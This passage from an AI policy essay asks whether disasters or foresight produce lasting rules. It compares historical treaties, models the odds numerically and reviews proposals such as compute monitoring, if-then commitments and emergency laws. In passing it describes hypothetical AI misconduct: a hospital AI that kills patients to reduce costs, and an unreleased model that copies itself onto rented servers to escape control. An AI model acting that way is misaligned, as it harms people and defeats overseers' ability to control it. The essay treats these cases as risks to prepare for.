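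| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | None | – | Binding | None before launch | Yes, little tested |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | None | – | Binding, looser for five members | IAEA inspections | Mostly |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | – | Binding | None | No |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | None | – | Condition of federal funding | Expert committees | Mostly, then relaxed |
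| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | None | – | Binding | None | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI, 2024 | None | – | Binding | Regulator can demand information | Too early |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | None | – | Binding | Developers' own reports | Too early |
| Autonomous weapons talks, 2014–26 | None | – | None yet | – | – |

Of the 11 disasters, 5 led to a binding rule that held, as did 4 of the 7 near-misses. Across all 28 cases, 13 produced a binding rule that has held, and only 5 of those followed a disaster. These proportions are rough. The cases are not a fair sample, because people argue about them for being famous or recent, and some could be classified differently. For example, someone who traced the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Cuban missile crisis would call it a response to a near-miss. The table is still good evidence that a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for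 a binding rule that holds, since a few clear cases are enough to show that, but it is poor evidence of how often disasters lead to one.

Having a draft ready seems to affect how quickly a response comes more than whether one comes. Where a draft existed and a lasting rule followed, the rule came within 87 days of the thalidomide story, five months of Chernobyl, eight months of the elixir deaths and ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. Where nobody had a draft, the response took much longer. The surveillance law took nearly four years and the Additional Protocol six, and the pandemic treaty is unfinished after almost seven. But negotiators had a complete inspection protocol before the anthrax letters, and it still wasn't adopted.

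Verification matters mostly when a country wants to cheat. The bans on blinding lasers and germ weapons both lack inspectors. Few armies wanted the lasers, but the Soviet Union wanted germ weapons and secretly kept developing them after it joined the ban.

The best predictor in the table of whether a rule held is how much the strongest party had to give up. In most cases where the rule held, that party gave up little, kept an exemption or expected to gain. Drug companies and DuPont gave up more, but governments could overrule them, and Nazi Germany's leaders had already lost the war. No rule in the table held for long against a party that badly wanted to break it and that nobody could stop. The usual list of postwar institutions suggests a different lesson, that enough suffering will persuade the powerful to accept limits.

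This argument risks being circular, because it is easy to decide after the fact that a government cared little about whatever it gave up. Some of the evidence avoids this problem because it predates the treaties. American officials said before the Outer Space Treaty that they had no plans to put bombs in orbit, and in 1995 anyone could have checked which armies stocked landmines.

### Why the link looks stronger than it is

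To support its claim that regimes follow failures, Chatham House cites Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, after which governments made banks hold more capital. Both are fair examples, but listing only such cases leaves out the disasters that changed no law, and Birkland found many of those. The 1918 influenza probably killed more people than the First World War, but it led to no comparable treaty. The Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people and led to many calls for better coordination, but to no new binding agreement.

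Disasters are also frequent enough that one precedes almost any law. Suppose a field has a major disaster every five years on average, at random times, and that disasters have no effect on legislation at all. The chance that at least one falls in the *T* years before a given law is

1 − e^(−*T*/5)

For ten years, that is 86%. Historians seldom fix the period in advance, so they can keep looking further back until they find something.

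Short gaps between a disaster and a law are harder to dismiss as coincidence. On the same assumptions, the chance of a disaster in the eight months before a law is about 12%, and in the 87 days before it about 5%. Even these figures make the evidence that disasters lead to laws look stronger than it is, because the elixir and thalidomide cases are famous partly for how quickly Congress acted. But the safety requirement that Congress added after the elixir and Senator Kefauver's use of the thalidomide story are direct evidence of a link.

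A loose definition of a shock causes the same problem as a long period. Some writers on AI count the release of ChatGPT as a warning shot, but if a product launch counts as a shock, almost every law will have a shock before it.

Successful prevention is missing from the record for a different reason. It leaves no event to remember, which makes foresight look less useful than it is. Nobody has accidentally started an epidemic with recombinant DNA. Either the guidelines helped or the danger was always small, and we can't tell which from the absence of an epidemic. Fredrickson himself thought people might one day look back on the affair as an aberration. Foresight can also look more useful than it is, because a ban on something nobody wanted, such as bombs in orbit, is easy to count as a success.

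A list of the institutions that followed disasters contains no successful takeovers, because people who lose power in a disaster don't get to write the rules afterwards. This is the most serious gap in the evidence on the danger of somebody seizing power, and it means we can learn very little from such a list about what would follow a takeover. The Reichstag fire led to fewer limits on the government, and Germany appears in the table as a success only because it later lost a war. For most hazards the gap hardly matters, since a disaster such as a reactor accident leaves the legislature standing.

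### What disasters still seem to do

After these corrections, a weaker claim still holds, which is that a shock can speed up a rule that was already on its way and change its content. Shocks work best on people who were indifferent, or who were comfortable with delay until the shock made it embarrassing, such as the members of Congress who held up the drug bill for five years.

A catastrophe is much less effective at persuading a party that has a strong reason to refuse binding rules, and it can give that party a stronger one. Hiroshima had that effect on Stalin, and the anthrax letters may have had it on American officials. Poorer countries learned from Covid not to share pathogens on trust. An AI disaster would probably also harden some governments against binding rules, even if it united others behind them, because a government that sees an AI system do great damage may conclude that it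 needs a better one.

Foresight also has a somewhat better record than its reputation suggests. It has produced binding rules several times, mostly where the parties gave up little. The Montreal Protocol required more of its signatories, who accepted real costs because they expected larger benefits. The rules for recombinant DNA were softer, partly because NIH did not want a law and partly because the danger began to look smaller while Congress was still debating.

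### Five conditions for agreement after a warning shot

A newsletter study of AI warning shots proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: an existing institution, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, political alignment and available solutions. It credits the IAEA, an existing institution, with the speed of the Chernobyl treaties. The conditions overlap, and the study describes them as a rough guide at best. They are derived from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid, so the other cases are a reasonable test of them. As of December 2026, AI partly meets two of the conditions, clear attribution and available solutions, and does not meet the other three. National laws require fewer conditions, because a legislature can act without harm abroad or a rival's consent.

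An existing institution mainly saves time, as the IAEA did after Chernobyl. But having one is not enough by itself. The IAEA was even stronger by the time of the Fukushima meltdown, and WHO was more than 70 years old when Covid began. An institution that requires consensus can even help objectors block an agreement, as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has done in talks on autonomous weapons. The EU has an AI Office with powers over companies, but no international AI body has both the technical staff and the trust that the IAEA had in 1986.

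Governments can act without clear attribution if a precaution seems worthwhile. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists knew what had caused the ozone hole. The dispute over where Covid came from, which the study treats as a barrier to cooperation, surely made relations between the United States and China worse, but negotiations on the annex are stuck on who gets vaccines. For AI, attribution has been possible at least once. OpenAI and METR published a detailed account of the Hugging Face breach about five weeks after the first reports. Everyone else had to rely on records held by the company that had caused it, and a government that wanted to hide such an incident could withhold the records.

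Harm that crosses borders gives governments a reason to talk, but it doesn't make them want the same rule. Covid reached every country and led to a treaty that no country can sign. Governments banned blinding lasers in three weeks, although the weapons had almost no victims anywhere. AI has caused far less cross-border harm than Chernobyl's fallout did. One of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September involved government websites in both Australia and the United States, but the damage was too small to give the two governments much of a shared grievance.

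Political alignment matters most, but it is the hardest factor to use in forecasting, because people tend to infer it from the agreement they are trying to explain. It is fairer to ask beforehand what each government expects to gain and lose. On ozone, the United States expected its benefits to be many times its costs. The same test is discouraging for strong limits on AI. Chatham House describes the United States and China as rivals for technological supremacy who cannot trust each other to limit military uses, and middle powers such as Britain as counting on AI for economic growth. Governments look able to agree to report accidents, but not to limit how capable AI systems may become.

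An available solution can be a text to sign or a technology to switch to. The text usually has to be ready beforehand if governments want to act while people are still frightened, but the technology can come later, as it did with CFCs. AI governance is best prepared in this respect. Congress has three serious bills, California has begun to certify evaluators, and diplomats have a draft on autonomous weapons. But there is no comparable treaty text on frontier models, and countries have not agreed on a way to check what developers in other countries are training.

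## Whether to entrench checks now or prepare for a disaster

People who want binding rules on powerful AI disagree about how much to rely on a disaster. Some want governments to act now because they may be unable to later. Some think politicians will act without a disaster once they understand that AI threatens them too. Others expect a disaster to help much less than campaigners hope. Other people would rather wait, since a rule written before anyone understands the danger may be wrong and hard to remove.

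### Losing the ability to act

Barnett (2026) asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments that later decided AI was too dangerous could still restrain it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that favours an eventual halt to frontier AI, but the argument doesn't depend on wanting a halt today.

Barnett has in mind a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing. To enforce it, governments would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that reduces the computing needed for training. This works only while dangerous models take a great deal of equipment to train. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can then run it. To prevent the training, inspectors have to watch a limited number of very large sites, but once the model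 exists, they have to watch almost every small one. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the biggest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and no government can prove to a rival that it has destroyed every copy.

Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder or impossible, and rates four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The reversible ones include AI companies' political influence and governments' refusal to accept inspection, since voters can replace a government that refuses. The five that are almost impossible to reverse are all technical, such as the release of a dangerous model and more efficient training methods, which researchers can't be made to forget.

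Training methods are also improving fast. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need 1,000 in a little over four years. At the fast end, that drop would take about 14 months.

Governments would get no clear signal that it was becoming too late to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers don't know what a model will be able to do until they train it, so a disaster could easily come too late for the controls it prompted to work. Barnett therefore recommends steps that cost relatively little now. Chips would report their location, small buyers would rent computing power instead of owning it, and developers would have to report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of hardware. Inspectors might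 work permanently on site at the developers, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at power plants.

The whole apparatus is controversial because somebody has to control it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call it an "Off Switch" and think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to have one. In their own comparison of scenarios, they rate the plan's risk of loss of control, misuse and war as low, but its risk of locking in a bad political order as medium. An agency that knows where every advanced chip is could stop a rogue model, but it could also cut off a president's opponents. The plan also limits who can build powerful AI much more than it limits what a government may do with the AI it already has.

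### Whether politicians need to see a disaster

Most past regulation dealt with hazards that killed people other than the politicians responsible for it. Few senators in 1937 expected to take Elixir Sulfanilamide, for example, so they could delay the drug bill without fearing for themselves. Some people argue that AI is different because a single failure might kill everyone, including politicians, and there may be no smaller failure first. Politicians who understood this would prepare for it in advance, as governments do for a possible war. The argument has some support from 2026, when President Trump went from calling AI warnings a hoax to signing a safety accord within weeks, even though nobody had died.

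The usual reply is that most people change their beliefs on such subjects in response to events they can feel and picture, and seldom in response to abstract forecasts. The research on near-misses supports this, since it was information about visible damage that made people take precautions. But a realistic fictional scenario might have some of the same effect, with far less harm than a disaster.

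Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a danger that governments understood before seeing it. The example is less encouraging than it looks, because governments that understood the bomb early hurried to build one. The United States reacted similarly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The satellite hurt nobody, but it frightened Americans, and within a year Congress had passed a large education act to help the country catch up. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. Politicians who fear a rival's AI more than AI in general will probably fund more AI development.

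AI also does not threaten all politicians equally. An AI-enabled coup would threaten legislators, judges and opposition parties, but a head of government who expects to control the systems may see an opportunity. If self-interest produces early checks, they will more likely come from a legislature than from a president's office. This roughly fits events in 2026, when the White House produced an accord without legal force and members of Congress made the stronger proposals.

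### Shocks that people miss or misread

Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* uses France before the Second World War to warn people in AI policy who expect a shock to make their proposals popular. France recognized the threat from German rearmament but prepared for the wrong attack. It worked harder on the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along its border, and German forces went around it in 1940.

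Leicht doubts that AI harms will arrive in steadily increasing sizes. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing a model, the first successful attack may come from a determined, well-funded group and could be enormous. Job losses, by contrast, could build up as employers hire slightly fewer people each year, without any month bad enough to make the news.

People might also fail to notice that AI was involved. A cyberattack planned with AI would look much like the work of a skilled gang, and governments would respond by tightening network security. Investigators might take years to trace a pandemic to a pathogen designed with AI. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another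 a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation and stopped following the story. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean and what to do next.

The essayist Gwern goes further and calls the idea of waiting for a warning shot circular. People who say they will worry once there is one are promising to believe in a risk when something convinces them of it. Since a warning shot by definition does little damage, they can always dismiss it as a minor bug that the company has fixed.

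Even people who recognise AI's role in a disaster may draw a conclusion that campaigners dislike. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* describes a terrorist who uses AI to make a plague, after which AI companies argue that they must move faster to build defences. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related result by modelling two developers racing towards artificial general intelligence. A disaster harms both equally, whichever deploys first, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. A warning shot that makes both expect a worse disaster therefore barely changes their incentive to race. It can even strengthen that incentive if each believes it is more likely than its rival to build AI safely. The result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and it no longer holds if the shock leads governments to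 make developers pay for the harm they cause.

These are good reasons not to rely on a shock, but some are overstated. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach, which no one would expect from the racing model. Leicht writes that near-misses don't count politically, but the breach led to bills, though not to a federal law. Leicht also suggests that only the first shock matters, because afterwards everyone has taken a side. American drug law is a counterexample, since Congress acted in 1938 after the elixir and again in 1962 after thalidomide.

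Leicht and Elmore both still recommend some preparation for shocks. Leicht wants policy groups to get much better at quickly establishing whether AI caused a harm, and to ally with unions and others who would have a say if the first big shock concerned jobs. Elmore would teach the public to understand the danger in general terms, because campaigners who describe one scenario in detail seem to be predicting it.

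### Waiting until the danger is clearer

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling any new technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. At first, governments can control the technology fairly easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but the technology has become part of the economy. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

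AI law already has examples of the first half of the dilemma. The EU's definition of a serious incident may not have covered the Hugging Face breach, and models below a fixed computing threshold become more capable every year. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work by the scholar Maas, adds that some early attempts to regulate online activity overreached. Maas would base rules on what AI systems can do rather than on their techniques, because techniques have both good and bad uses and don't correspond neatly to particular harms.

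Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma and did not conclude that governments should wait, but Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma and ignore the remedies. These include making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options available, and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones. The last remedy conflicts with Barnett's plan, which depends on keeping chips in a few huge data centres. Concentrating chips makes AI easier to inspect but also easier for one person to control, and neither side has a good solution to this tradeoff.

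Governments have often coped with the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that they did best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as most pollution does, or when a few competent organisations ran it and could build in several layers of safety, as in aviation and nuclear power. They did worse when the harm depended on how people chose to use the technology, or when one name covered many different activities. AI has both problems, although there are no more frontier developers than airlines. The article recommends acting early under uncertainty, keeping the rules easy to tighten or loosen, and giving expert bodies more of the decisions, though it concedes that this last step would take power from elected bodies.

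In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while still learning about its dangers. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, they find that faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models two ways of learning about a technology: scaling it up, which is risky if it can't be scaled back down, and letting time pass, which delays the benefits. The firm in the model knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm to others, or stands to gain more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed outcome from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The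 firm may choose any scale up to the cap. If it stays below the cap, it probably knows something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. They also prove that no other policy with the same guarantee is one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this policy, because it would let a regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. But the regulator in the model always wants what is best for society, so the proof doesn't apply to a government that wants the technology for itself.

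A pause to learn is not always the best use of time either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that safety research on today's models may lose some of its value as models improve. In its formula, knowledge keeps a share e^(−*d*Δ*F*) of its value when capability rises by Δ*F*, so with *d* = ln 2, each unit of progress halves that value. Stronger models might also speed up the research. Both are reasons to postpone some of the research, but a developer who does so runs the earlier models with less protection.

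The best argument for waiting is that it keeps options open, but acting and waiting can each close some off. A legislature can repeal a bad AI law, with some difficulty, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that extra safeguards usually add a fixed expense, while the damage from a failure in a system connected to others can multiply. Casper and colleagues reply that governments can at least require the evidence they are waiting for. Together, these points defeat the case for doing nothing, but not the case against detailed rules that are hard to change.

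### An illustrative model

A short calculation shows how much someone who counts on a disaster is assuming. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure these rates. Suppose that in a typical year the rate of a survivable galvanizing disaster is *w* = 0.10, the rate at which governments lose the ability to impose rules is *c* = 0.05, and the rate of irrecoverable harm is *x* = 0.02. The chance that the disaster comes first is

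*w* / (*w* + *c* + *x*) = 0.10 / 0.17 ≈ 0.59

Legislators then need *T* years to pass a law, and either of the other events could still happen in the meantime. The chance that neither does is e^(−*T*(*c* + *x*)). If the law takes two years, the overall chance of passing it in time is 0.59 × 0.87, or about 0.51. If a good draft is ready and the law takes six months, the chance is about 0.57.

| Assumption | Law takes two years | Draft ready, law takes six months |
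|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Survivable disasters twice as likely | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Survivable disasters half as likely | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Loss of ability to act twice as likely | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Loss of ability to act half as likely | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Irrecoverable harm twice as likely | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Irrecoverable harm half as likely | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| All three twice as likely | 0.44 | 0.55 |
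| Only half of disasters lead to binding rules | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The last row, the share of disasters that lead to binding rules, matters most. The starting value of half is close to the historical rate, since 9 of the 18 disasters and near-misses compared above led to a binding rule that held, though famous cases are a poor sample. If three-quarters of disasters led to rules, the chance with a two-year delay would rise from 0.26 to 0.38, a much bigger gain than a ready draft brings by saving time. Among the yearly rates, *w* and *c* have the largest effects, which are about equal. A ready draft adds only six points at the starting rates, but it would add ten if AI moved faster and all three rates doubled.

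The table counts only the first disaster. If that disaster doesn't lead to rules and the odds then stay the same, a later one still could. Disasters that lead to rules would then arrive at a rate of 0.05 a year, and the chances in the last row would improve to 0.36 and 0.40. If Leicht is right that only the first shock counts, the chances would not improve.

Suppose legislators also have a 5% chance each year of passing an equally good law without a disaster. With a draft ready, the overall chance of a law in time rises from 0.40 to about 0.58. On these numbers, a 5% annual chance of acting early adds several times as much to the overall chance as legislating faster after a disaster does. Campaigners can pursue both with the same draft.

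The model holds the rates constant, though *c* and *x* will probably rise as AI improves. It also treats the events as independent, but a disaster could cause governments to lose control or give a ruler an excuse to seize it. It counts every binding rule as a success, which ignores the harm bad early rules could do and the possibility that a weak law will delay a strong one. Someone who thinks most early rules would be harmful should give much less weight to the 5% chance of acting early. The model also doesn't count victims, so it can't be used to judge whether a disaster followed by a good law would be better than no disaster and no law.

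### What to make permanent

The Collingridge dilemma is less severe if legislators treat the parts of an AI law differently. Computing thresholds, test methods and lists of dangerous abilities depend on current knowledge, so they belong in regulations that an expert body can revise, like the ozone treaty's schedules. It is worth entrenching the parts that hardly depend on how AI works, such as the duty to report incidents, inspectors' right to enter, their protection from dismissal, and the legislature's power to end an emergency. These parts also let a government decide later how strict to be, because it will already have reports and inspectors.

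Several AI companies have voluntarily adopted if-then commitments, in which they name a dangerous ability and say what they will do if a model turns out to have it. Legislators could write similar rules into law. These should be easier to pass than an immediate restriction, because nobody has to predict when a model will gain the ability, and a legislator who doubts that AI will ever help build a biological weapon gives up little by agreeing to act if it does.

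The ability is hard to measure. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players had to pay into a common fund to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When nobody knew exactly how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. A threshold that is too sensitive also produces false alarms until people stop believing it, and one that is too lax lets harm build up. Letting observed incidents trigger some duties as well may be safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a system modeled on pandemic plans, in which governments would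 move from monitoring a type of incident to requiring reports, audits and new certification as it spreads.

Capability thresholds are poorly suited to guarding against a takeover, because a lawful government or a usurper could use the same planning or hacking skills. A legislature could instead base the trigger on how AI is used, for example by requiring its own approval before AI systems replace more than a small share of the soldiers or police in any command.

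Governments can also write emergency plans in advance, without agreeing on how likely the emergency is. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented servers. Officials can ask today who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to shut the servers down. Planning around the most likely threat has a poor record. Influenza topped Britain's register of risks from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations did not allow for a virus that people spread without symptoms.

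In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated how useful government powers would be in different AI emergencies. They found that existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber emergencies but were much less ready for loss of control or a concentration of power. The finding is tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 powers, each at most twice.

Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies file their own if-then plans with a public registry, which would check them for gaps and conflicts. A company that broke its promises might forfeit a bond. In other fields, similar institutions developed after disasters and improved with practice. Mengesha argues that AI crises may be too severe and too fast for that, so the registry has to exist before one happens.

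China has a general emergency law that it could apply to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the law's four phases of prevention, early warning, response and reconstruction. Such a law allows a quick response, but it can also give a government sudden new powers, as the emergency article in Germany's constitution did in 1933. Anyone drafting an AI emergency law should therefore first specify how the emergency ends, by requiring a legislative vote to continue it and protecting the legislature's ability to meet.

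Review dates need the same care, because an expiry date can end a check on the government, as it did with the American independent counsel. It would be sensible to make emergency powers expire unless the legislature renews them, and to keep inspections and reporting duties in force unless it repeals them. Both kinds of rule would get a regular review, and if the legislature could not agree, the emergency powers would end and the checks would stay in force.

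### Hoping for a disaster

Elmore writes, "I will never hope for a disaster", and calls such hopes callous and a distraction from preventing one. A milder attitude is easier to defend. Someone who expects a catastrophe sooner or later may reasonably prefer that a small one come first, and the preference alone hurts nobody.

Preparing to act after a disaster may lead campaigners to work less hard to prevent it, or to oppose a modest law because it would relieve the pressure for a stronger one. They may also present an ambiguous test result as a near-catastrophe, which damages the credibility they will need later. Richard Benedick forbade his delegation to exaggerate the ozone science for much the same reason.

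In the illustrative model, doubling the rate of survivable disasters raises the chance of a law in time from 0.51 to 0.64. But carelessness that made survivable disasters more common would probably make irrecoverable ones more common too. If both rates doubled, the chance of a law in time would rise only to 0.58, and society would face twice as many survivable disasters and twice the yearly risk of irrecoverable harm. Nobody who cares about the victims should want that, and deliberately causing a disaster to win support for a law would be indefensible.

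A frightened legislature may also write a bad law. Frightened people care more about a danger but don't understand it any better, so mistaken beliefs from before the disaster end up in the statute. Strict rules might hold back the most careful developers and let reckless ones abroad take the lead.

Speed alone does not make a law bad. Congress added the safety requirement for new drugs within months of the elixir deaths, but it did so in a bill that opponents had been criticizing in detail for years and that both chambers had to pass, whereas the Reichstag Fire Decree needed only a signature.
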